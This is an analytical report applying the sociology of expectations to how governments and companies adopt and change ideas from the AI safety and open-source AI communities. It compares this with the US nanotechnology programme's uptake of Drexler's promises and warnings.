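# How states and firms take up and change the ideas of AI safety and open-source communities

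## What an expectation is, and which communities are meant

Small communities of researchers and volunteers developed several ideas that governments and large companies now use to deal with artificial intelligence (AI). People concerned with AI safety, the effort to prevent harm from AI systems, proposed that developers promise to pause when a system becomes too dangerous, that testers examine models before release, and that the most powerful models require a licence. Programmers in the open-source tradition, which lets anyone use and alter published software, built their own AI models and gave them away. States and firms have often changed these ideas as they adopted them.

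The sociology of expectations offers a way to study such changes. It examines how claims about the future arise, spread and shape funding, research and policy. It is a branch of science and technology studies, the social study of how science and technology are made. The Expectations Network, a group of scholars in this field, dates from 2002.

### Promises and warnings

Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, defined expectations as "real time representations of future technological situations and capabilities". "Real time" means that the representation exists and has effects now, whatever happens later. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, described this approach as a move "from looking into the future to looking at the future". Sociologists who work this way ask who makes a forecast, who believes it and what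 they do as a result, and leave aside whether it will come true. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, noted that influential expectations are always shared, and Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, added that people gradually stop asking for reasons to hold them.

This report uses a slightly narrower definition, which is more useful for tracing ideas about AI. An expectation is a publicly stated claim about what a technology will do, whether a promise or a warning, that leads others to act. This excludes private hunches and predictions that everyone ignores.

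Warnings count as expectations too, even though promises attract people to a technology and warnings ought to drive them off. Borup and Konrad classed threats and risks as "negative" expectations, but suspected that hopeful ones outnumber them in most fields. The two usually come together. Brown and Michael, for example, studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs in human patients, which promised a convenient supply of organs but also raised the fear that animal diseases would cross into people.

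A warning about a technology can also draw people into building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, has argued for more than two decades that machines far more intelligent than people would probably kill everyone. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that Yudkowsky was "critical in the decision to start OpenAI", according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile from September 2025. OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) dates the company's announcement to December 11, 2015. The company went on to build some of the most powerful AI systems in the world. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) describes how a promise helps to fulfil itself by drawing in investment, talent and legitimacy. The warning about AI drew in the same things. A technology powerful enough to end humanity is also powerful enough to be worth having, and anyone who thinks rivals are careless has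 a reason to build it first.

The evidence for this case is a founder's later account of his own motives, which is weaker than a document from 2015 would be, and company founders rarely have only one motive. The same profile reports that in 2010 Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought, to the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, who became its first major investor. This shows a personal connection, but not that a warning moved Thiel to invest.

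### The AI safety community

The AI safety community consists mostly of rationalists, effective altruists and alignment researchers, and many people belong to more than one of these groups. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Ahmed and colleagues, treats them as a single community with its own shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

The rationalists are a loose, largely online movement devoted to improving one's reasoning, and Yudkowsky is their central figure. According to TIME's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the community blog LessWrong in 2009. Their fear of AI rests on three claims. The first, which Yudkowsky calls orthogonality, is that intelligence and benevolence are separate traits, so a system does not become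 kinder as it becomes more capable. The second, instrumental convergence, is that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a capable system with a harmless goal may still do enormous damage in pursuit of it. The usual example is a machine told to make paper clips that destroys humanity for raw materials. The third is that a system that can improve itself may pass human ability too quickly for anyone to correct it. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) traces this idea, the "intelligence explosion", to I. J. Good in the 1960s.

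Effective altruists came to the same fear through charity. They try to work out, from evidence and calculation, where money or time does the most good. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) describes how the movement's organisations rank causes by importance, tractability (whether anyone can do much about the problem) and neglectedness (how little others already do). Extinction scores very high on importance for longtermists, who give great weight to the welfare of future generations, and for years hardly anyone worked on extinction by AI. Many of the organisations therefore moved from global poverty towards AI risk. Critics saw this as a slide from evidence into speculation. Taillandier and colleagues see a dispute that continues inside the movement, and the people they interviewed often doubted their own numbers.

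This group mainly added money and people. Its largest funder was Open Philanthropy, set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the former journalist Cari Tuna. In 2018 it recommended more than $170 million in grants across AI risk, biosecurity, criminal justice and animal welfare. Taillandier and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which the group's adherents were mostly young, white and male, and one in five attended one of the world's top twenty universities. Governments and technology firms recruit from the same universities, which probably helped the movement's ideas spread.

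Alignment researchers work on the technical problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) surveys the main lines of work, which include interpretability (explaining a model's internal computations), scalable oversight (supervising systems that know more than their supervisors) and tests for dangerous capabilities. Some of these researchers work at non-profits such as MIRI and Redwood Research. Others work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so these firms may adopt ideas from their own staff.

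The AI safety community has never had one list of demands. Yudkowsky first wanted to build a "friendly" AI himself. By 2023 he wanted a total halt, with international agreements that would permit airstrikes on data centres that broke the rules. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that the letter received over 30,000 signatures. It also records an objection from AI ethics researchers, who study problems such as bias and discrimination, that the letter put speculative dangers ahead of harm that AI companies were already causing.

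Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy. Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both signed it. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) suggested that the lack of detail was much of the appeal for company heads, since the statement advertised the power of their products. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, said the statement was short because people object to small details and a longer text can bury its main point. Both explanations can be true. The warning has since reached a wider audience. Fortune (2026) placed the senators Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz among those now giving it a hearing, after years in which it seldom left research circles and effective altruist forums.

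### The open-source AI community

Open-source AI grew out of an older dispute over who controls software. In 1983 the programmer Richard Stallman began the free software movement, which held that users should be free to run, study, change and share programs. "Free" referred to liberty, not price. In 1998 some of his sympathisers adopted the term "open source" and gave businesses a more practical argument, that code improves when many people can inspect and repair it.

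EleutherAI carried this over to language models. It began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord, soon after OpenAI described its model GPT-3 without letting anyone download it. The volunteers set out to build an equivalent in public. They released a large collection of training text, the Pile, and then a series of models, the largest of which had 20 billion parameters and came out in 2022. LAION, a German non-profit that volunteers founded in 2021, did similar work for images. Its LAION-5B dataset lists more than five billion pictures on the web with their captions, and the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion trained their model on part of it.

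These groups expected openness to let researchers outside the big companies study a modern model directly, and to let others repeat the work and find its mistakes. They also expected it to keep a technology that might matter enormously from belonging only to the few firms able to pay for it. In March 2023, the same month as the letter asking for a pause, LAION launched a petition for a publicly funded international supercomputing centre, with about 100,000 specialised chips, to train large open models.

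The term "open source" comes from software and fits AI imperfectly. A programmer who has a program's source code has what its author had. A trained model consists of weights (also called parameters), billions of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell from them which data or methods produced them. "Open weights" means that a developer has published these numbers, with or without the data, the code or a free licence. "Open source" is a stricter term, and the Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition for software since 1998, published one for AI in October 2024. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the result. Some free-software advocates thought even this too lax, because it does not always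 require the data themselves. EleutherAI published data, code and weights together. By contrast, a company that publishes only the weights, under a licence that forbids certain uses, has released an open-weight model, even if it calls the model open source.

### Where the two communities disagree

Safety and openness conflict over the release of powerful models. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, correct faults and withdraw the model. It can do none of this once other people have downloaded the weights, and they can retrain the model, often cheaply, until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. On this argument, if a future model could help someone make a biological weapon, releasing its weights would make that help permanently available to everyone.

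Defenders of release answer that the right measure is marginal risk, the harm a person could do with the open model beyond what they could do with a search engine or a rival product. They add that secrecy leaves the public to trust a few companies whose claims nobody outside can check. The dispute is partly about facts, such as how dangerous a given model is and whether one developer's restraint achieves anything when others publish. It is also about whether misuse by many people is worse than control by a few, and people who agree on every fact can still disagree about that.

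The two communities overlap. Bristow and colleagues list the risk of open models among the questions that divide people across the field, and alignment researchers outside the companies often depend on open weights because they cannot examine the inside of a model they can use only through a website. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, count EleutherAI itself among the organisations whose papers represent AI safety research. Connor Leahy, one of its founders, later started an alignment company and campaigned against the race to build ever more capable systems.

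### Absorbed, diluted, inverted

When a state or firm takes up an idea, this report calls the idea *absorbed* if the adopter keeps its main demands intact, *diluted* if the adopter keeps the name but weakens the demands or makes them optional, and *inverted* if the adopter uses it to support what its originators meant it to prevent. These are working categories made for this comparison, not established terms in the sociology of expectations.

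Suppose researchers propose that companies stop training a model once it fails a specified test, and that the law require them to do so. A government that passes such a law has absorbed the proposal. A company that publishes a policy under which it "may consider" stopping has diluted it. A company that cites its own policy as proof that no law is necessary has inverted it, even if the policy is good.

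Inversion is the hardest of the three to establish, because it depends on how an idea is used. *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) gives an example from outside AI, drawing on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. The Truman administration spoke of a "right to safety" to protect Black Americans from white mobs. Murakawa argues that officials lent legitimacy to lawful violence by defining the evil as "lawless" violence, and that reform went into modernising the police and eventually helped to increase the prison population. Prison growth in the United States had many other causes, so this example is mainly an illustration of the pattern.

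Open-source AI offers a smaller, documented example. Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, reproduces an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board in October 2022 and that became public through the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. Altman proposed releasing a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run at home, before Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, or someone else did. He thought the release would discourage others from publishing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". He was proposing to publish a model so that fewer people would build their own, whereas EleutherAI and LAION had published their work so that more people could. OpenAI did not release the weights of a new language model until August 2025, so the email is evidence only of a motive under discussion.

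Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. What did the originators demand, and of whom?
2. Who adopted the idea?
3. Which of the demands survived?
4. What did the adopter use the idea to justify?

The answers can change with the date. Yudkowsky called for a total halt in 2023, and by that standard a company that cites his warnings as its reason for building powerful AI has plainly reversed them. But in 2005 he was pursuing friendly AI himself, and a laboratory that sets out to build AI safely is much closer to that project. The fair comparison is with what the originators were asking for when the adopter acted. The third question does not apply to some ideas, because they contain nothing to dilute. The one-sentence statement of 2023 contained no demands, so a company head could sign it without giving anything up.

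Official definitions can also mislead here. Harding and Kirk-Giannini borrow a distinction from philosophy between a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying, and an operative concept, which governs what they actually do. Many AI safety organisations define their subject as harm from AI in general and then treat bias or privacy as marginal to it. A government may likewise repeat a community's definition word for word but fund something else under it, so answering the third question requires examining budgets, rules and decisions as well as texts.

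Similar wording alone does not prove influence. Drug regulators required tests before sale, and nuclear regulators issued licences, long before anyone proposed either for AI, so an official who suggests them may never have heard of LessWrong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that even neighbouring research fields rediscover each other's concepts without citing them. Influence becomes credible when there is evidence of contact, such as a citation, a record of who drafted a text, an adviser who came from the community, or an unusual technical detail that two documents are unlikely to share by chance.

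## How the sociology of expectations explains changes in an idea

The sociology of expectations gives several reasons to expect that an idea will change as it passes from the people who thought of it to people with the power to act on it. Sociologists developed most of these explanations before AI became a subject of policy, by studying chemistry, medicine, agriculture and finance. Some concern the few people who first make a claim, and others concern a whole country that has come to believe one.

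### From promise to requirement

Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, who study how technologies develop, based one of the best-known explanations on the rise of membrane technology. Membranes are thin barriers that let some substances through and hold others back. Engineers use them to remove salt from seawater, and doctors use them to clean the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. Van Lente and Rip described how a social world formed around the promise of membranes while much of the technology was still only a possibility.

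The sociology of expectations describes the change as a promise-requirement cycle. Someone claims that a technology could do something valuable. If enough people find this plausible, the claim creates new roles for laboratories, such as pioneer, supplier, doubter or laggard. Everyone concerned now has to take a position, because a firm that does nothing appears to be falling behind. People then fill these roles with work of their own, often work they already know how to do. As this work accumulates, others begin to treat the promise as a requirement that any serious laboratory or government ought to pursue, and the results lead to new promises. Van Lente wrote in *Forceful Futures* (2000) that promises "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions".

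The space also protects the work inside it. Van Lente called it a "possibility space", and Brown (2006), in *Shifting tenses*, explained that future possibilities count for more there than disappointing results in the present. Van Lente saw this at the chemical company Akzo, where expectations shaped the agenda of a research project and protected it.

An idea can therefore change as it spreads, because the person who makes a promise does not control the work that others use it to justify. A promise that few people take up can stay close to its author's intentions, but a successful one attracts people who have their own projects, budgets and rivals.

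### The economics of promises

Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* examines what happens when promises become the usual way to fund and govern new technology. He speaks of economics because promises affect money, patents and regulations as well as beliefs. A promise needs a problem that people already take seriously and a promise-maker they find credible. Joly sums up the pattern as "You have a problem and I have the solution." Anyone who accepts the offer also accepts the speaker's account of the problem.

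Advocates of a technology can keep the same solution while changing the problem it is meant to solve. In the 1980s, advocates of genetically modified crops presented them as an answer to world hunger and deadly diseases, and later as an answer to global warming and the key to sustainable farming. Molecular biologists also had to dismiss rival solutions, so they presented conventional plant breeding as an old technique with little potential left.

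Certain words make a promise hard to refuse. Van Lente borrowed the term "ideograph" for a word such as "progress" or "freedom", which nearly everyone supports and nobody has to define. Joly adds two other sources of pressure, the fear of falling behind and the appeal to moral duty. In France, activists who opposed genetically modified plants were accused of keeping a treatment from children with cystic fibrosis, because developers had modified one kind of maize to produce a digestive enzyme. The treatment turned out to be obtainable in other ways. "Safety" and "openness" have some of the same force. Few officials would argue for danger or secrecy, so a state can endorse either word without accepting what the people who popularised it meant by it.

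Promoters also tell different stories to different audiences. They tell investors and patent offices that a technology is a breakthrough, but tell people worried about its risks that it is nothing unusual. Promoters of genetically modified crops, for example, say that farmers have always altered the genes of their crops. Joly thinks this breeds distrust once people hear both stories. Until then, a trade ministry and a safety regulator may each adopt an idea under the same name and mean different things by it.

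As money and skill collect around one option, the others become harder to revive. Joly describes how many options narrow to a single promise, which becomes a requirement and finally a necessity. This happens partly for material reasons, since a widely used technology tends to become cheaper, better understood and easier to connect to other equipment. It may therefore keep its lead even after people stop believing the original promise. In his example from agricultural research, the commitment to modified plants shut out ecological methods that might have had wide benefits. For the same reason, the form in which a state first adopts an idea may outlast the arguments for it.

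Open-source software is one of Joly's main examples of a different arrangement, in which users work on their own problems and share what they learn. He notes that progress is slow and loosely coordinated, and that many people wait for others to do the work. Patient associations that take part in medical research, which he groups with open source, sometimes end up as testing grounds for pharmaceutical companies. This suggests that a community can keep its practice and still lose control of the purpose it serves.

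### Confidence and distance

Joly explains why people accept a promise. To explain what happens to its caveats, Brown and Michael used the "certainty trough", which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie developed in a study of nuclear missile guidance. The trough appears when people's uncertainty about a piece of knowledge is plotted against their distance from those who produce it. The curve is high at both ends and low in the middle. The producers are cautious because they have watched experiments go wrong. At the far end, people who are committed to a rival technology or opposed on moral grounds are also doubtful. The most confident people are in between, and they use the knowledge without producing it.

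Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons, regulators and patients' representatives about xenotransplantation. They also used focus groups and older documents. In the early 1990s, one British company expected to begin clinical trials in 1996. Many people believed that the main obstacle was hyperacute rejection, the body's immediate attack on a foreign organ. According to a commercial researcher, scientists got past that barrier only to find others behind it. A government regulator remembered that transplants of whole organs had seemed to be "just round the corner". For that reason, the official committee advising the government included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, although animal cells might also be used in the brain. The committee's membership did not change when the expectation faded.

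Scientists become less cautious when they look for investment. They act as users of their own results and speak with an entrepreneur's confidence. Brown and Michael see no contradiction in this, since one person can have two roles, but they see a problem of accountability. Entrepreneurs profit at once from a rise in the share price, while investors, patients and governments bear most of the losses if the promise fails. Policymakers are badly placed to notice the difference because, as Brown points out, they rarely hear the doubts that people voice privately in laboratories and boardrooms.

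Brown and Michael also asked people how they now saw their former hopes. Most described early optimism and later disappointment, but they disagreed about whether this would happen again with stem cells. A kidney surgeon thought it would not, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do" and stem cells faced no such obstacle. A researcher at the Roslin Institute, known for its work on cloning, expected stem cells to meet the same difficulties. Each account of the past was also an argument about what to support now. Past warnings can be used similarly, since people can cite the same uneventful decade as evidence that the danger was imaginary or that the precautions worked.

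These are recollections, and the surgeon admitted to "being wise after the event". Brown and Michael note that people tend to revise their past expectations to fit what happened. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how people use old promises than of how confident anyone was in the early 1990s.

### From a small group's vision to a shared one

Stephen Hilgartner, who studied the rise of synthetic biology (the engineering of living organisms), used the term "vanguard visions" for visions of the future that a small group promotes and the wider society has not yet accepted. The historian W. Patrick McCray has a related term, "visioneers". Unlike armchair futurists, many visioneers had advanced training in science or engineering and carried out detailed studies to realise their ideas, according to *A Brief History of a Short Hype*. The volunteers of EleutherAI fit this description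 well, because they built the kind of model they wanted everyone to have. Campaigners for a pause in AI development had no comparable way to demonstrate what they wanted.

A vanguard's vision has to compete with visions that institutions already support. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for these established visions in 2009, in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials presented the state as the responsible regulator of a dangerous force, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a means of national development. The technology was much the same in both countries, but officials linked it to different ideas of the state's role.

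In 2015, Jasanoff revised the definition of imaginaries to "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed" visions of a desirable future (quoted in Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, *Shaping the future*). She also extended the term beyond nations to companies, social movements and professional societies, so AI laboratories as well as governments can have imaginaries.

*Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, from Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, reserves the term "sociotechnical imaginary" for visions that "take hold in other minds" and that people have begun to turn into reality, so one persuasive person's vision does not qualify on its own. A small community is most likely to lose control of its vision when others take it up, because the people who must now act on it already have commitments of their own. A government that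 sees itself as the leader of a technological race will probably find it easier to adopt the parts of a safety proposal that promise leadership than the parts that call for slowing down. The Program also describes imaginaries as both the ends of policy and a means of legitimating it, so an official can sincerely want a safe technology and also use that wish to justify a larger budget.

### Using an idea and changing practice

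Performativity helps distinguish a government's borrowing of a community's words from a real change in what it does. The philosopher J. L. Austin observed that some sentences carry out an action, as when a person makes a promise by saying "I promise" in the right circumstances. Sociologists extended the concept to claims and theories that help change what they describe. Their standard example is the Black–Scholes–Merton model, a formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo argued that traders took up the formula in the 1970s and that market prices then moved towards those it gave for a time.

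MacKenzie later distinguished several degrees of performativity, and *Performativity* (Mäki, 2013) gives the definitions in full. Performativity is generic when people in the economy use a theory, and effective when their use of it affects economic processes. It is "Barnesian", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when using the theory makes the economy more like the theory's description. When the economy becomes less like the description, MacKenzie calls this counterperformativity.

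The distinction between generic and effective performativity also applies to policy. A ministry that writes "frontier safety" into a strategy paper has made generic use of the phrase. The use becomes effective if the ministry then hires testers, moves money or blocks the release of a model. Absorption requires effective use, while dilution can leave little more than generic use. Inversion may also involve very effective use, so counting how often officials use a term does not show whether the idea has succeeded or been reversed.

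Mäki thinks the sociologists have misused Austin. Saying "I promise" is making a promise, not causing one. A theory of prices changes a market only when people learn it, believe it, persuade others and act on it. This is ordinary cause and effect, and in Mäki's view it is people, not theories, who shape the economy. Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, objects that MacKenzie gave no rule for telling generic use of a model from use that affects the market. Traders are part of the market, so when they start to use a new model they always change the market at least a little.

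Both objections are sound, and a researcher tracing a policy idea can answer both in practice. To answer Mäki's, the researcher can name the people who carried the idea from one place to another. To answer Ortmann's, the researcher can say in advance which rule, budget or decision has to change before the use counts as effective. Otherwise the test becomes too easy to pass. Healy (2006), in *MacKenzie's Engine*, made a similar complaint about economics. People produce markets by acting together, so every market is "performed" in a weak sense that tells us very little.

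### Three predictions

The certainty trough suggests that a claim loses its conditions as it passes from one group to another. The people who first state an idea know what it depends on, such as a reliable test or an independent judge, but those who take it over know the conclusion better than the reasons for it. One can check this by comparing the conditions in successive versions of an idea, from the first proposal through company policy to law.

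However, the theory directly covers only one of two kinds of condition. Brown and Michael studied doubts about facts, such as whether a transplanted organ would survive. The other kind is the terms of a demand, such as "stop if the model fails this test". These terms plausibly also get lost with distance, but that is an inference. Lawmakers might instead make them more exact, because a law needs definitions, thresholds and penalties that an essay can leave out. If the official version of an idea is more exact than the original and keeps its demands, the prediction has failed.

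The promise-requirement cycle and Joly's account of problems both imply that **the adopter's problem replaces the originator's**, because adopters bring their own reasons to the work. A proposal written to prevent extinction may become a way to find weaknesses in foreign systems at a defence ministry, or a way to reassure customers at a trade ministry. An adopter's staffing, spending and choice of what to test show this change better than a policy's stated purpose does. The prediction fails if an adopter makes substantial sacrifices to solve the originators' problem.

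Institutions maintain a vision once it becomes an imaginary, which suggests that **its originators lose the authority to define its terms**. Whoever writes the regulations, awards the contracts or owns the best-known product then decides what counts as "safe", "open" or "frontier". Who sits on the body that sets a definition matters as much as the wording, as the British committee with a transplant surgeon and no neurologist shows. The prediction fails where the original community still controls the definition and others follow it. For open-source AI, the test is whether companies and governments use the Open Source Initiative's definition when it is inconvenient to them.

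These three changes can occur separately. A company might keep every condition of a safety test and apply it to a new problem, or a government might let the originators write a definition and then ignore it. If all three predictions hold, absorption should be rare and limited to adopters who were close to the originators or already had the same problem.

The word "performativity" is a small test case. Austin, who wanted to understand language, used it for single utterances that succeed only when conventions about the speaker and the setting are met. Sociologists, who wanted to explain markets, applied it to whole fields of research, where no such convention defines success. Mäki later asked that the term return to its original use. Ortmann instead proposed a new classification that keeps much of what the sociologists had found helpful. All three predictions hold, but this is an easy case,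 since scholars can redefine a word with little effort and Austin, who died in 1960, could not object. Governments that redefine a licence or a safety test have more to gain and face more resistance.

### Objections to the theory

Scholars built most of this theory on promises, whereas many of the AI safety community's ideas began as warnings. But sociologists also study promises and warnings together, as Selin (2006) did for nanotechnology, so the theory is more relevant to those ideas than this difference implies. Joly suggests that broader claims for a technology provoke stronger counter-narratives. He also cites climate change as a feared future that changes how people act now, provided they are collectively convinced of it. Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society cites *Frankenstein* as a dark vision that entered the shared imagination.

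Promises and warnings still differ in ways that the theory does not fully explain. A person who makes a promise usually asks for resources from people who can hope to share in the benefits, while a warning asks someone to give something up. A promise also creates work for others, but a demand to stop creates little work unless it comes with a request for tests, research or inspectors. One might therefore expect the parts of a warning that create jobs and budgets to survive better than the part that asks for restraint. A warning can also look false because people heeded it and the disaster did not happen. Ortmann's category of "reflexive" performativity covers such cases, in which the effects of a claim change whether it is true.

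A more serious objection is that these sociologists tend to set aside whether a claim is true. They have a good reason, since nobody can check a forecast on the day it begins to attract money. But whether the claim is true often determines what happens later. Pig organs disappointed people in the 1990s mainly because the human immune system attacked them, and no change in rhetoric would have helped. In 2022, however, surgeons transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a living patient, and others have since transplanted pig kidneys. Someone who had studied only how hopes rise and fall could not have told whether pig organs had failed for good or were only delayed.

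Proponents of the theory concede much of this. Brown and Michael insist on distinguishing representations of the future from actual events, and they remark that the past is "littered with failed futures". MacKenzie rejected what he called the "crude claim" that any formula for option prices would have worked if people with enough authority had proposed it. Mäki adds that a theory can change the world and also describe it accurately. For AI, it follows that evidence that a warning has been influential is not evidence that it is false. For example, a laboratory may gain from saying that its models are dangerous even when they are.

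A simpler explanation for official interest in AI is that officials respond to what the technology can now do. If a system can find serious flaws in software, a government has a reason to test it, whoever first proposed testing. Two comparisons can help decide between this explanation and the sociological one. The first is whether a policy followed a new capability or contact with the people who had the idea. The second is whether states that face the same systems at the same time respond alike, as they should if capability explains everything. The nuclear policies of the United States and South Korea are a reminder that states often respond differently to the same technology. Both explanations can also be true, with capability explaining when officials act and the available ideas explaining what they choose to do.

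The effect of a new capability on policy is hard to separate completely from the influence of safety researchers' expectations. Officials seldom observe a capability themselves. They read the result of a test, and somebody decided what to test for and what result should cause alarm. If safety researchers designed the test, their expectations have shaped what the government regards as fact. That does not make the result false, but a policy that follows a new capability is not, by itself, evidence against the researchers' influence.

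Self-interest is another rival explanation, particularly for companies. A firm may weaken a promise to pause simply because pausing is expensive, even if its managers understand every caveat perfectly. The certainty trough and self-interest make different predictions in some cases. If distance is the cause, conditions that cost a company little should disappear as readily as those that cost it a lot. If self-interest is the cause, the company should keep the conditions that cost it little, such as publishing a summary of its tests, and drop or soften the ones that could delay a product.

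## Nanotechnology: Drexler's vision and the US national programme

Nanotechnology is a good first case because the American engineer K. Eric Drexler supplied both its best-known promise and its best-known warning, and because the US government made its main decisions about them more than twenty years ago. Materials often behave differently at the scale of nanometres, or billionths of a metre. Gold particles that small, for instance, have a different colour and melting point. The word "nanotechnology" usually covers any work on matter at this scale, but Drexler used it in a much narrower sense.

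### A promise and a warning in one book

In 1986 Drexler, then a research affiliate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published *Engines of Creation*, a popular book about hypothetical machines called "molecular assemblers". These would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded only where a designer wanted. People could then make almost anything from common materials, cheaply and without pollution, and assemblers could build more assemblers. *Bridging the Gaps* (López, 2004) describes the route that Drexler foresaw, in which engineers would adapt the protein machines in living cells, use them to build machines out of other materials, and use those to build assemblers of every kind. Drexler's main evidence that engineers could build molecular factories was the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins according to genetic instructions.

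Drexler compared the likely effects of nanotechnology to "the industrial revolution, antibiotics, and nuclear weapons all rolled up in one", as quoted by Sparrow (2007) in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*. In the book he also warned that a self-copying machine might go on copying itself until it had consumed every living thing, an outcome he named "grey goo". In a chapter called "Engines of Destruction", he wrote that self-copying machines and thinking machines endangered humanity and all other life, as Baum (2003) reports in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

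Drexler thought the technology was inevitable, so he asked society to study the consequences in advance and find ways to keep it benign, not to stop its development. He also maintained that the danger of abuse made "vigorous research by the U.S. and its allies imperative". His warning was therefore partly an argument for building the technology. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he explained that he had feared the public would be so taken with the benefits that they would ignore the risks.

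Drexler and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute in California to prepare society for nanotechnology. Jones, a physicist who took part in the debates about nanotechnology, writes in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* (2011) that Drexler's following included accomplished computer scientists and rich technology entrepreneurs. It also overlapped with supporters of cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Jones describes Drexler as well trained but never a member of any of the scientific communities that would have to judge his work. Drexler received a doctorate from MIT in 1991 and published a technical book, *Nanosystems*, in 1992, but few specialists examined it in detail.

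Grey goo reached a far larger audience in April 2000, when Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote about it in *Wired*. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* followed in 2002. Jones notes that the people who most admired the radical vision also did most to publicise its horrors. He explains this with the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's argument that debating the ethics of a speculative technology makes it seem more likely to arrive.

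### A programme for everyone

President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015), this made the United States the first country with a formal national effort in the field, although Jones points out that Britain's trade department had started a nanotechnology programme in 1988. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) describes the initiative, which gave no grants of its own, as a mechanism for coordinating research across federal agencies.

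The initiative's promoters wrote about the future much as Drexler had. A 1999 government brochure was titled *Nanotechnology: Shaping the World Atom by Atom*, and the report that announced the initiative spoke of "the Next Industrial Revolution". López compared *Engines of Creation* with a later volume edited by Mihail Roco, a leading official of the initiative, and William Bainbridge. Their technical claims differed, but López found that both used techniques from science fiction to bridge the gap between what laboratories could do and what they might do one day. One document that helped to win support for the initiative predicted that nanotechnology would have at least as much impact as antibiotics, the integrated circuit and plastics combined. Drexler's list had also included antibiotics, though this may be a coincidence, since they are an obvious example of progress. The document left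 out the nuclear weapons on Drexler's list, which fits its purpose of raising money.

Officials defined the field by size. In *Expectations and the Emergence of Nanotechnology* (2007), Selin observes that such definitions lack charisma, and that dreams and promises made up for this. The definition also let chemists, materials scientists and biologists who already worked with very small structures join without changing their projects, whereas nobody had built one of Drexler's assemblers. Borup and Konrad called nanotechnology an "umbrella term" that had brought existing fields together, and noted that some scientists found the label confining.

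The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi coined the word "nanotechnology" in 1974 for very precise machining, but Drexler's writing made it famous. By 2003 so many people used it for other things that Drexler had renamed his own goal "molecular manufacturing". This is what one would expect from the theory of imaginaries once a government has adopted a vision and researchers depend on it for money.

Promoters of nanotechnology, like promoters of modified crops, called their technology revolutionary when they discussed benefits and familiar when they discussed hazards. Sparrow found both claims in official reports, textbooks and popular accounts. As evidence of familiarity, promoters noted that car tyres had contained nanoscale carbon for decades, and even that Roman glassmakers had used tiny particles of gold and silver. Arie Rip described the same pattern in 2006. Sparrow does not accuse everyone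 of cynicism, and he allows that a careful writer could reconcile the two claims. But he thinks the comparison with old materials misleads people about risk, because engineered particles have uniform sizes and structures that soot and exhaust fumes lack.

### The act of 2003

On December 3, 2003, the president signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). It authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over the four years from 2005, but did not itself provide the money. Its aims included American leadership, industrial competitiveness and faster use of research by private companies. The Environmental Protection Agency's share was about $25 million, less than one per cent, although other agencies could also pay for work on risks.

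An earlier version of the bill had called for a study of molecular manufacturing, to judge its technical merits and, if possible, set out a timetable and research agenda. In the final text, Congress instead requested a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. This is a different process, already used in industry, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as water does when it freezes into crystals. The New Atlantis, a journal that follows science policy, complained in early 2004 that the change had made the study useless.

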